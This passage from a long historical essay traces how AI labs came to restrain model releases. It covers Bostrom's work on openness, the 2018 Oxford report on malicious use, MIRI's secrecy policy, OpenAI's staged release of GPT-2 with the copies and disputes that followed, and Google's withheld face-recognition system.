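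He objected to openness near the end of a race to build superintelligent AI. A laboratory might have a working system but need another six months to make it controllable. If its rivals are years behind, it can wait. If they have read all its papers and copied its code, one of them may launch an uncontrolled system during those six months. Openness brings competitors closer together, which makes waiting riskier and makes safety measures that slow the system down harder to justify.

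Bostrom also found several long-term arguments for openness. It makes a small group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. It lets outsiders find dangers that a laboratory's staff would rather not see, and competitors who expect to share in the rewards have less reason to rush. People who care mostly about those alive today may also prefer openness because it could bring the benefits sooner. Bostrom thought that developers should share their safety techniques in any case.

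He therefore considered a policy of starting open and closing later, but noted that if a laboratory can close whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share advanced AI with anyone. Musk's lawyers could have made a similar argument against OpenAI.

The policy is very close to the one in Sutskever's email, but the dates make it unlikely that Sutskever took it from the paper. Bostrom and Sutskever were answering the same question about the same new company, and may have reached the same answer separately. Neither was mainly worried about the risk OpenAI cited in 2019, that people might use GPT-2 to produce deceptive or abusive text. Bostrom mentioned cyberattacks, surveillance and autonomous weapons, but as possible exceptions to a generally open policy. He also noted that most basic AI research has no single application, which makes such exceptions hard to define.

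Bostrom's paper draws mostly on the economics of innovation. Its clearest use of biology is a footnote comparing AI developers with flu researchers, whose work on more transmissible viruses had alarmed epidemiologists in neighbouring fields. Bostrom used the comparison to argue for openness, in the form of letting outsiders examine safety.

By August 2016 his vocabulary had reached the debate. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that many people feared the "information hazards" of publishing the code for a machine with general intelligence. She suggested that developers might publish the part of the code that states a system's goal but not the part that pursues it, and she wanted the leading companies to agree on guidelines for what to share. This is good evidence that the debate took vocabulary from Oxford, but it comes from a sympathetic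 outsider and not from OpenAI.

### Goodfellow's other worry

On 11 August 2016, eight days after Krakovna's article appeared, Ian Goodfellow, an AI researcher then working at OpenAI, answered a question on Quora about when AI safety would become a serious issue. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis about how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane found no use of the phrase "malicious use of AI" earlier than Goodfellow's answer.

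Goodfellow thought malicious use by people was the most important issue in AI safety. Many people feared a superintelligent machine with goals its makers had not intended, but he called the focus on preventing such goals "dangerously limited". He argued that because people want different things, some will build machines to act against others. People were already using simple AI to defeat CAPTCHAs, and he expected the harm to grow as the technology advanced.

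The reason OpenAI gave in 2019 is much closer to Goodfellow's than to Bostrom's, which counts against an Oxford origin. Goodfellow had stated his publicly as an OpenAI employee six months before the Oxford workshop, while criticizing the kind of worry for which Bostrom was best known. In their 2018 report on the subject, FHI and its partners thanked Goodfellow first among those who had commented on drafts or discussed the subject with them. Some of the influence may therefore have run from OpenAI to Oxford.

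Shevlane found the first use of a phrase, but people had worried about criminals using computers long before it. Goodfellow identified the danger that OpenAI later cited, but in the passage Shevlane quotes, he does not discuss whether researchers should stop publishing. Someone still had to connect the danger with the release of models.

### The Oxford workshop and the 2018 report

Researchers made that connection at a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of FHI chaired it with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a similar institute at Cambridge. The 36 listed participants included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI, researchers and staff from DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, the security engineers Ross Anderson and Ben Laurie, and Guy Collyer, from a group working to reduce biological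 risks. Bostrom and Sutskever are not on the list.

On the first day, participants heard talks on computer security, AI and robotics, then discussed possible attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which measures seemed useful and practical. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The record therefore shows who attended, but not whether the OpenAI staff learned about publication there or taught others about it.

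The report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), appeared a year later. Seven of its 26 authors gave FHI as an affiliation, four came from the Cambridge centre, and three (Amodei, Clark and Michael Page) were at OpenAI. Page was still at the Centre for Effective Altruism when he attended the workshop. Two other authors worked for the security company Endgame.

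The third recommendation by Brundage and colleagues, which Jeremy Howard cited in 2019, was to import good practice from fields "such as computer security". Their example was red teaming, in which a group of experts attacks an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. They raised coordinated vulnerability disclosure in a separate list of topics for research, where they meant disclosing flaws in AI systems, not holding models back.

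They discussed publishing AI research separately, mostly by raising questions. They asked whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay results for security reasons, and suggested four approaches to investigate.

| Approach | How it would work | Precedent | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before publication | Researchers consider what people could do with a new capability, then decide how much to publish | Computer security and biotechnology | It may be too early to know which research is dangerous |
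| Central access | Customers use a model on the provider's computers, under limits and conditions | Commercial image-recognition services | Users may reconstruct the model from its answers, and providers gain power |
| Sharing with trusted groups | Only organisations with good security and ethical standards receive the capability | Companies that exchange information about cyberattacks | Someone has to decide whom to trust |
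| Lessons from other dual-use fields | Researchers study earlier attempts at control | Chemistry, biology, nuclear technology and cryptography | Export controls on cryptography worked badly |

The second approach became structured access, and the third resembles the trusted access that developers offered for some models in 2026. Neither was entirely new. Companies already sold AI as an online service for commercial reasons, and Brundage and colleagues asked whether doing so could also prevent misuse. They did not suggest releasing a family of models from smallest to largest, which is how OpenAI released GPT-2.

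They gave software that imitates a particular person's voice as an example of something perhaps too risky to publish in full. An imitator who had only the idea would still have a lot of work to do, but publishing the trained model with instructions would remove most of it. They wanted any restrictions to take account of the benefits of openness, and they did not expect secrecy about code to stop a well-funded opponent, who could steal it.

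They also warned companies not to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was competition, and asked anyone who borrowed a practice such as responsible disclosure to explain publicly why it was appropriate. A company that followed this advice would leave historians better evidence than one that only announced a danger.

The paper cites only one work by Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, on the long-term dangers of very capable systems. Although he had commented on the paper, it cites none of his three papers on information and openness, and its proposals on publication do not use his terms. Instead, it cites rules from a security conference and presents the biologists' debate about dangerous flu research as a model of healthy discussion. It also cites a 2017 article in *Health Security* on balancing the public risks and benefits of research. Two of that article's three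 authors worked at FHI, so biological caution reached AI partly through Oxford.

### OpenAI's summary and Charter

Brundage and colleagues published the report on 21 February 2018. The report named computer security as one example of a mature field, but OpenAI's own summary turned the third recommendation into the heading "Learn from cybersecurity", which mentioned no other field. Under that heading OpenAI listed red teaming, forecasting threats and the confidential reporting of flaws. It put pre-publication risk assessment and selective sharing under a different heading, about the dual-use nature of AI. OpenAI's summary therefore did not present withholding research as a lesson specifically from computer security.

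OpenAI also said in the summary that it had spent the previous two years researching and settling its internal policies on these issues, which dates the start of that work to early 2016, soon after Sutskever's email and about a year before the workshop. Shevlane, who interviewed people at OpenAI, found that some of them had already been thinking about the problems of open publishing when the report came out. OpenAI had a reason to present itself as far-sighted, but Sutskever's email supports its account.

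In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI was then publishing most of its AI research, but it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. According to Shevlane, no other prominent AI laboratory was publicly making this argument.

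This sentence is closer to Bostrom's position than anything else OpenAI wrote in these years. He too had recommended sharing safety work while becoming more careful about other technical results, and Paul Christiano, who had commented on his paper, was by then working on safety at OpenAI. But a laboratory that thinks its methods may be dangerous could easily decide to keep publishing safety research without having read Bostrom, so the sentence is only weak evidence that his paper influenced people at OpenAI.

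Unlike the email, the Charter mentions security. In 2016 Sutskever feared that somebody would build an AI nobody could control. The Charter's phrase "security concerns" suggests thieves, hostile governments and criminals, who were the subject of the report two months earlier. The workshop and the report may well have given OpenAI's leaders this second reason for a policy they already held. The reason could also have come from inside OpenAI, through Goodfellow.

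Neither the summary nor the Charter's sentence on publishing mentions the unilateralist's curse. The omission is only weak evidence against Oxford's influence, since OpenAI had little reason to explain its thinking in such short public documents.

### A stricter policy in California

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000, went further than OpenAI. Its director, Nate Soares, announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results internal unless staff explicitly decided to publish them, reversing the usual practice of publishing unless there is a reason not to.

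Soares feared that MIRI's work might help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. He also wanted researchers to pursue ideas without first asking whether they would be safe to publish.

MIRI adopted its policy because of the long-term danger of advanced AI, which makes the policy the clearest example from these years of restraint based on ideas like Bostrom's. Most of the rival explanations fit badly. MIRI had no product to protect and little commercial reputation to lose, it was not waiting for a vendor to repair a flaw, and it did not work with viruses.

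The ideas did not necessarily come from Oxford. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* cites Yudkowsky on the threat from superintelligent machines. FHI and MIRI had been exchanging ideas for years, and MIRI was often the source on this subject. OpenAI published its Charter seven months before MIRI's policy, so the policy cannot have inspired the Charter, although Yudkowsky's earlier writing could have influenced both.

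### Origin or conduit?

How far OpenAI drew on Oxford depends on the idea in question. FHI was at most one origin of the argument that openness makes a race to superintelligence more dangerous, which was shared by a circle that included Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their readers. Bostrom gave the argument its fullest academic treatment, but Alexander and Sutskever had discussed a version of it before his paper appeared.

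The practices that Brundage and colleagues proposed came largely from computer security, biology and commercial software. FHI carried them into AI by bringing security engineers and AI researchers together, collecting the precedents and turning them into questions about publishing AI. Somebody else might have done this, but no other report of similar scope existed on the subject in early 2018.

The worry about malicious use is the hardest to trace to a source. Goodfellow had it at OpenAI in 2016, and FHI's researchers had it by the time they planned the workshop. Amodei and Clark may have brought it to Oxford, or their visit may have made them more worried. The documents fit both possibilities about equally well.

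Brundage moved from Oxford to OpenAI in 2018, after commenting on Bostrom's openness paper, chairing the workshop and leading the writing of the report. In February 2019, he, Amodei, Clark and four others wrote the GPT-2 announcement. One co-author of the report, by then at OpenAI, told Shevlane that on publication norms "talk is cheap" and that doing something about them was harder. This remark suggests that at least one person saw the company's later restraint as a way of acting on the report.

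The claim that OpenAI would not have become more cautious about publishing without Oxford looks weak on this record. OpenAI's leaders had intended since January 2016 to publish less, and the documents do not show that they needed FHI to reach that view. It is more plausible that Oxford hastened the change. Sutskever had expected OpenAI to become less open gradually as it approached advanced AI, and GPT-2 was plainly not advanced AI. The workshop and the report gave the company a reason to start earlier, with a much weaker model that people could already misuse.

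## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user gives it, and withheld all but the smallest version. It released the larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. This is the best-documented decision of its kind, because OpenAI explained it several times and participants later described it to a researcher from Oxford. The case should support the Oxford explanation, since Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the announcement, had come from FHI the year before.

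### Four models in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, the model continued with a news story featuring a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI judged that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects and did worse on technical ones. It also made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

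The model came in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters in the weights. Larger versions wrote more coherently.

| 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A report on misuse and a model contract for sharing |
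| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text and an updated report |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's report on the staged release. Its lead author, Irene Solaiman, later wrote the survey of access levels described earlier. The model sizes in the table come from this report. OpenAI originally gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters.

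From May, OpenAI also shared larger versions with four university groups, which studied whether readers believe the model's text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it shows and whether software can detect its output. Under the standard contract, a partner had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds. A company protecting a trade secret would probably have kept the right to refuse on other grounds too.

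### The wording of the announcement

The seven authors called their decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". They feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam, all of which someone could attempt with a 2019 model.

OpenAI then quoted its Charter's prediction that it would publish less, and suggested that GPT-2 might mark "the early beginnings" of the concerns behind that prediction. It was "not sure" that limiting the release was "the right decision today", but thought AI researchers would eventually need publication norms. The Charter was already ten months old, so OpenAI had not invented this reason for GPT-2.

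People seldom withhold something they admit may be harmless. The Oxford explanation predicts this kind of practice run with a weak model better than the other explanations do.

OpenAI was vaguer when it named biotechnology and cybersecurity as precedents, and did not say what either field had concluded. It hoped GPT-2 would serve AI researchers as a case study, and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months.

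OpenAI knew that other researchers could copy GPT-2. It hoped that a staged release would limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion.

Eleven people commented on drafts of the announcement. They included Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's governance group, GovAI, and Jeffrey Ding and Brian Tse, who worked with it. Most of the others were OpenAI staff or academics in law or language processing, and one, Tasha McCauley, was on OpenAI's board. None of the eleven was a biologist or a security engineer, so Oxford was better represented than either of the fields OpenAI named. But people who comment on a draft announcement usually see it after the main decision is made, which would explain why GovAI never claimed a part in this decision.

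### What staff remembered

For his thesis, Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, including some at OpenAI. He was not a neutral observer, since he worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was part of FHI for most of that time, and joined DeepMind in April 2022. If anything, his connection to FHI made him likely to notice Oxford's influence. He presents the 2018 report on malicious use as background to the decision, but neither of the two staff members he quotes on how OpenAI made the decision mentions FHI or Bostrom.

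One interviewee, a senior member of OpenAI whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that staff kept trying out the model during 2018 as it improved. They asked one another whether they had made "deep fakes for text" and whether they should worry about it. Some people told Cameron not to release the model before the American midterm elections that November. Another interviewee recalled the misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections.

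Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated false stories in an airport about Theresa May and Brexit, and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron posted samples for colleagues, taking care not to pick only the best, and they became much more alarmed. They didn't need a theory from Oxford to worry about a machine that produced plausible lies, a little over two years after an election in which lies on social media had been a scandal.

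Cameron also said that withholding the model was partly "a symbolic thing", a chance to see what would happen if a laboratory departed from the default. Cameron expected progress to keep accelerating, and thought that if researchers did not start changing their publication norms while the idea still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would matter. Robin, a member of OpenAI's policy team, agreed that there had been "some symbolism".

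On 29 January, Google researchers published a blog post about Transformer-XL, a related design, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. Cameron and others read this and concluded that Google would soon have the same ability and would release it in the ordinary way. They wanted to speak first so they could "frame" the subject. OpenAI made its announcement 16 days after Google's post.

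These are memories from a year or more after the event, and staff who had taken a lot of criticism had reason to present themselves as far-sighted. The remark about Google is more credible than the rest because it is unflattering and the date of the post supports it. A 2019 statement also shows that staff disagreed. Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher quoted in The Gradient, said that people who began in favour of release tended to soften as they considered the risks, and that he was sad for the amateurs who could not build things with GPT-2. The messages colleagues sent in reply to Cameron's samples would be better evidence, if OpenAI has kept them.

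### Accusations of hype

Critics soon said that OpenAI was exaggerating. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some researchers saw the staged release as a smart precaution and others saw it as a publicity stunt. OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before other scientists, and it was about to start raising money from investors.

One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2's perplexity on a standard test was 0.8 lower than the previous record, "So it's dangerous now." Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. The score on that test had indeed fallen only from 18.3 to 17.48. But Eric Zelikman, the Stanford student who defended OpenAI in The Gradient, pointed to another test, which requires a model to follow a long passage before guessing its last word, where the score had fallen from 99 to 8.6. The second test was more relevant because OpenAI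 was worried about long, coherent passages.

Shevlane thinks this kind of suspicion is hard to avoid. AI research advances in small steps, and scientists compete for credit for each one. A laboratory that calls its model uniquely dangerous is also claiming that it is uniquely capable, and rivals will hear this as a boast.

### Security arguments for openness

The digital-rights group EFF objected that same month to the phrase "responsible disclosure", because there was no vendor to notify and OpenAI had given no date for publication. EFF argued that waiting would make things worse, since powerful institutions would copy the model while the public knew little about it. It also feared that private laboratories, which already had reasons to keep their data and code secret, would take OpenAI's decision as permission to do so.

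OpenAI first used the term "staged release" in May, in an update to its original announcement. In November, it wrote of its "original staged release plan". Staff may have had such a plan in February without mentioning it, or the company may have revised its account afterward. Either way, the policy came to resemble coordinated disclosure, with a sequence of steps leading to publication, only after critics had pointed out that it did not. Nothing shows that their complaints caused the change. OpenAI justified the May release by saying that many others could already train a model of that size.

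Rowan Zellers, who led the work on the fake-news generator Grover, used a security argument too. "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it," he told Shevlane, arguing that researchers could not prepare defences against a model they could not study. Shevlane asked why it was safer to release a generator with its detector than to hand out 1,000 machine guns with 1,000 bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that the public should not get the guns, but thought researchers should, so that they could work on better defences. Another academic Shevlane interviewed called such reasoning motivated, and doubted that giving everyone early nuclear technology would have produced good defences against nuclear weapons.

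The detectors were not accurate enough to settle the matter in favour of release. In August, OpenAI said that a useful detector would have to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time, while existing methods managed about 95 per cent at best. If a website carried a million posts, 1 per cent of them written by a model, a detector that was wrong about 5 per cent of posts of either kind would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 model-written posts. It would also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, fewer than one in ten would be.

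### Followers

Hugging Face, a company publicly committed to open source, trained its own GPT-2 shortly after the announcement. In May it said that it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work it had borrowed, and that everyone expected the full model soon. The Israeli company AI21 Labs also followed OpenAI's schedule, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem, though it said that people overemphasised the danger of fake news. Withholding models appeared to be a growing norm in 2019, but some developers did it out of politeness.

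Zellers's team had asked OpenAI for access to GPT-2, but OpenAI offered a demonstration of one of the middle-sized versions, without the weights. The team built Grover instead, in April and May. They published the training code, which OpenAI had not done, but gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email. Zellers vetted applicants by searching for their names on Google. He kept that version from the public mainly because releasing it might "rub people the wrong way", and the team published it in September, once similar models were available.

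### Connor Leahy changes his mind

In June Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone talked him out of it. Leahy told Shevlane that he had thought OpenAI was a big organisation hoarding information, and that the sense that the model was dangerous had made copying it more attractive. Google gave him free computing worth about $43,000, and he spent about 200 hours on the project during a university vacation.

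Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, talked to Leahy the next day. Clark explained how someone might misuse such a model, using examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. The conversation left Leahy more worried but still inclined to publish.

He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, the Berkeley institute that had adopted its own policy of secrecy the year before. Shlegeris told him that the model would probably do little direct harm, but that the example he set mattered. Developers of far more powerful systems would need time to make them safe, Shlegeris argued, and would be more likely to take it if the field already had a norm of respecting colleagues who asked for a delay. Leahy, who did not want to become famous as the first person to break that norm, agreed at once and kept the model private.

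Leahy's account is the most direct evidence in this episode that long-term worries about AI caused restraint. He heard an argument about misuse and an argument about future AI, and he says the second changed his decision. The evidence is not conclusive, because he already admired MIRI and might have listened to anyone who worked there. His model also turned out to be much worse than GPT-2, so the world lost little when he withheld it. Because the argument reached him from Berkeley, his account is weaker evidence that Oxford caused the restraint.

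### The copies that came out

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it. They emailed some of GPT-2's authors with technical questions and received no answer. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, they published a full-sized copy that performed almost as well as the original.

Estimates of the cost of such a copy varied. Gokaslan and Cohen used free computing worth $500,000, but they trained ten models, and the first was the best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could make one for under $10,000. Shevlane puts the ordinary price at $25,000 to $50,000, well below Howard's February estimate of $100,000.

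Google supplied the computing for both the Brown copy and Leahy's, and also helped with Grover and CTRL. Its cloud business was competing with the chip-maker NVIDIA and wanted to show that Google's own chips were the easiest way to train large models. According to Gokaslan, the Google team asked the students to release their copy quietly because it did not want headlines about handing out dangerous computing power. OpenAI's delay therefore conflicted with the commercial interests of a company that sold the computing needed to replicate GPT-2.

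In September, researchers at the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. A user could tell CTRL what kind of text to write, such as posts in the style of a Reddit forum on conspiracy theories. This removed a limitation that critics had cited when they called GPT-2 harmless. The researchers compared their release to information security, where people who build defences need access to the tools of attack. In a companion paper, some of them argued that scientists cannot be expected to regulate themselves, and that a model's effects depend mostly on what others do with it later. Shevlane finds this circular, since the researchers used their supposed inability to hold back as a reason for not doing so.

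Shevlane estimates that OpenAI delayed malicious users by four to seven months, longer than the month or two that some critics had predicted. The Brown students' copy appeared after six months and CTRL after seven. The four-month figure presumably allows for Grover, whose largest version a determined person might have obtained by email. But the policy also shortened the delay by prompting the Grover team and the Brown students, who could not study OpenAI's model, to build their own.

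### The Partnership on AI

In early March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, charities and researchers, held a dinner to discuss publication. The guests disagreed about whether corporate laboratories should check for malicious uses before publishing a paper. A member of the Partnership's staff told Shevlane that one guest, who had recently designed the review process at a large laboratory, left keen to look into adding such a check.

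That June the Partnership and OpenAI began a longer project on publication norms, which produced a list of questions for researchers to ask themselves. Researchers were to imagine regretting the publication a year later and say why, and to consider how society might differ in 20 years because of the work. Biologists would have recognised this as a form of risk assessment, but nobody had the power to act on the answers.

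Salesforce was an early user. Its researchers answered the questions with an in-house ethics team, then released CTRL. They wrote that they had sought outside review instead of "self-governance", and that the Partnership drew on values from across society. But they had dealt only with the Partnership's staff, who made no recommendation either way and had to sign confidentiality agreements. The staff asked Salesforce to say clearly in its paper that the member organisations had played no part. Salesforce later declined to show Shevlane its answers.

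The Partnership's work helped make it normal to discuss the harm a model might do before publishing the model. It is weaker evidence of restraint, because a company could follow the whole procedure and still release everything it had planned to.

### Why OpenAI finished the sequence

OpenAI watched online forums throughout 2019 for signs that people were planning to misuse GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers, from curious amateurs to state-backed groups, known in security as advanced persistent threats. They found some talk of misuse but no sign that anyone was building tools for it, and admitted that they would probably have missed work by a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

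They blamed press coverage of the announcement for the talk, most of which had faded by mid-May. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. A laboratory following his 2011 paper might have withheld the model without telling journalists that it was dangerous. OpenAI accepted the publicity, presumably because it wanted to set a precedent and could not do so in secret.

When OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, it reported that readers rated the model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. Releasing the full model therefore added little risk. Cameron conceded to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

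But models of that size had been available since August, so the final two months of delay had protected hardly anyone. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that other developers would have "a test case of a full staged release process". By then, it was delaying mostly to set an example and very little out of fear of misuse.

### The dispute of March 2025

Six years later, OpenAI gave a different account in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as capable as people at most work, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and preferred to release systems and learn from their use.

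thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes what seems to be an earlier and blunter version of the passage, in which the caution was "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release" the model. The current version says that it "initially" didn't.

Brundage, who had left the company, accused it of rewriting history. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that he asked what part of the decision had rested on a belief in a sudden leap and answered, "None of it." He said OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually and shared lessons at each step, which was the approach it now claimed to prefer, and that many security experts had thanked it. He suspected the company of trying to make caution look foolish, so that anyone with a concern would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan.

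Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made the idea of a sudden leap well known, so OpenAI's account would give their circle much of the credit or blame for the decision. Unexpectedly, Brundage, the former FHI researcher, denied OpenAI's account.

Both accounts came long after the event from people with something at stake, and the 2019 documents partly support each. Brundage is right that the announcement doesn't mention a sudden leap and that OpenAI feared fake news and spam. His claim that gradual release had been the approach all along is less convincing, because OpenAI did not mention stages until May. OpenAI is right that it was practising for more powerful systems, as Cameron had told Shevlane years earlier, but it could have wanted to practise without expecting a leap. Cameron argued that progress would be fast and that norms take years to change.

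Sutskever, who signed the announcement, is a reason to hesitate over "none", because in January 2016 he had argued privately that the possibility of a sudden takeoff was a reason to share less. Clark, another author, has since become warier of this kind of reasoning. *3rd June 2024* (Willison, 2024) quotes his warning that it is "a big problem" to use imagined future risks to justify present policies. Because Clark had helped to make the decision, his warning counts as a small admission that imagined risks had played a part in his thinking.

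### Applying the checklist

**Oxford.** Three of the people who wrote the announcement had also helped write the 2018 report, so they certainly knew the idea of withholding research to prevent misuse. They could have come to fear GPT-2 just by using it, as their colleagues did. But the idea of rehearsing a cautious release with a model that might be harmless probably came from Oxford, because security researchers hold back flaws that are already dangerous and companies hold back what may embarrass them.

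But the idea also had support outside Oxford. Shlegeris argued for it from Berkeley, and OpenAI's Charter pointed the same way. Without FHI, OpenAI would probably still have worried about GPT-2 and might have withheld it for a while, but it would have been less likely to make the delay a public experiment, or to do so as early as 2019. This gives only moderate support to the claim that FHI hastened restraint, because no private document from before the decision has come to light. The claim that FHI supplied only vocabulary has less support, since OpenAI used almost none of FHI's terms.

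**Computer security.** The phrase borrowed from this field is weak evidence of its influence, because it would be about as likely under any of the explanations. Better evidence is that OpenAI analysed attackers as security specialists do and shared its larger models with partners who worked on defences. But these practices came after February, and they shaped how OpenAI carried out the release more than whether it withheld the model. By August, Solaiman and colleagues had conceded that "security through obscurity" could not work once OpenAI had described the model and published a smaller one.

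Little beyond one word in the announcement suggests that the staged release was modeled on biology. OpenAI reviewed the model after training it, consulted no biologists on the draft and set up no formal body to approve the release. Solaiman and colleagues did cite a biological precedent when they looked for a better way to vet outside researchers, but it concerned the sharing of genetic data, not dangerous viruses.

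Corporate caution seems a weak explanation for the decision to withhold GPT-2. OpenAI had no language product to protect in February 2019, and a firm worried about its reputation would have withheld the model quietly. Staff expected an angry reaction, and Cameron said they "weren't naive about how badly this would pan out". Publicity is a more plausible commercial motive, and the announcement did end with an invitation to apply for jobs. But publicity would not have required OpenAI to spend nine months studying misuse, or to keep withholding the full model after others had published theirs. Competition with Google probably affected the date and tone of the announcement more than the decision itself.

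The reason OpenAI gave also affected its later releases. In 2021 it released CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, in stages, for what Robin told Shevlane were basically the same reasons as with GPT-2. The early stages showed staff that people were using CLIP to steer image generators, a use they had not paid much attention to beforehand. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI had kept the weights and sold access through a service it could monitor. Robin called that "unfinished business from GPT-2", although by then OpenAI also had a product to sell.

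## Models withheld for reputational and commercial reasons

OpenAI had no language product to protect when it withheld GPT-2. Google, Microsoft and Facebook, which had products, lawyers and recent scandals, each withheld models over the next few years with much less publicity. If ordinary corporate caution is enough to explain release restraint, it should explain these cases, and it should also have led companies to withhold models before 2019, as Google did at least once.

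### Google and face recognition

By 2011 Google had built a system that could identify the people in a photograph of a room. According to the Star Tribune, its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, told an audience at the University of Minnesota that the system had a 50 per cent chance of recognising anyone who faced the camera and appeared in at least 13 pictures online. Google had considered adding it to Goggles, a mobile app that identified buildings and paintings. Google's photo-sharing service, Picasa, already recognised users' friends, but the new system created the danger that people could also identify strangers.

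Google first held back its face recognition system in 2010. That February it had launched Buzz, a social network that published lists of the people its users emailed most. IT Pro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms* reports that Google then postponed the system's launch until it had done more testing, and that Schmidt presented the delay as proof that the company had listened to its critics.

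Hartmut Neven, the engineer in charge, was franker in CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces* (March 2011). He said the work had often stalled because colleagues worried about how privacy advocates would react, and that an established company has to be "way more conservative than a little startup that has nothing to lose". He also described women's fear that a man in a bar could photograph them and find out where they lived. Google complained that CNN had taken the interview out of context, but Search Engine Land's *Google Not Planning To Release Mobile Face Recognition* shows that the complaint was about whether a launch was coming. Google confirmed that it would not put face recognition in a mobile app without very strict privacy controls.

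On 31 May Schmidt told a conference, "We built that technology, and we withheld it." As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop. He worried that an "evil dictator" could use it, according to CNN's *Google taking more cautious stance on privacy* (2011), which also reports that Google had begun to put lawyers and policy specialists on its product teams. By 2014 he was stressing the danger to Google itself. In a talk reported in Hattem's *Google* (2014), he said the company was so heavily criticised that releasing such a product by mistake would be "a real disaster to the company".

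This is release restraint by any reasonable definition, and Google explained it publicly three years before *Superintelligence*, when FHI was only beginning to turn towards AI. Google didn't need Bostrom to foresee that a stalker could use the technology with a camera phone. The claim that developers would never have restrained their releases without FHI is therefore not true of the practice as a whole.

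Google's decision is weaker evidence against the claim that FHI hastened restraint, because Google withheld a product, and companies aren't generally expected to launch every product they build. OpenAI withheld a research result in a field where researchers expected to share their models, so somebody had to extend the caution from products to research.

Fear of misuse and fear of scandal are also hard to separate here, because the scandal would have come from the misuse. Neven's remark about startups is the best evidence that reputation mattered, since it is unflattering to Google. But it doesn't show that Schmidt's concern about a dictator was a rationalization, because an executive can fear both the harm and the bad press.

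Consumer Watchdog was sceptical in *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*, pointing out that Google had since bought a face-recognition company. Google nevertheless kept to a similar policy, announcing in December 2018 that its cloud business had chosen not to sell general-purpose face recognition "before working through important technology and policy questions". It cited the need to avoid "abuse and harmful outcomes", and added that some other companies had chosen differently. Amazon and Microsoft were both selling such services, so the refusal also gave Google good publicity.

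Google did not mention Illinois's biometric privacy law, though it had reason to consider it. The law lets people sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent, with penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation, according to Business Standard. For a hypothetical million victims, the minimum penalty would total $1 billion. Google was fighting a lawsuit under this law when it announced its refusal, and won dismissal later that month. In early 2019, *Google, Facebook, and the Legal Mess Over Face Scanning* (Roberts, 2019) put the two companies' possible liability in the billions. The lawsuit makes a legal motive more plausible, but no document connects the lawsuit to the decision.

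Facebook built a similar tool and also kept it back. Allyn's *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* reports that two small companies, PimEyes and Clearview AI, offered face search anyway. Neven's distinction between an established company and a startup with nothing to lose predicted this pattern well.

### Five systems after GPT-2

In the year after OpenAI's announcement, large companies held back at least five systems in whole or in part.

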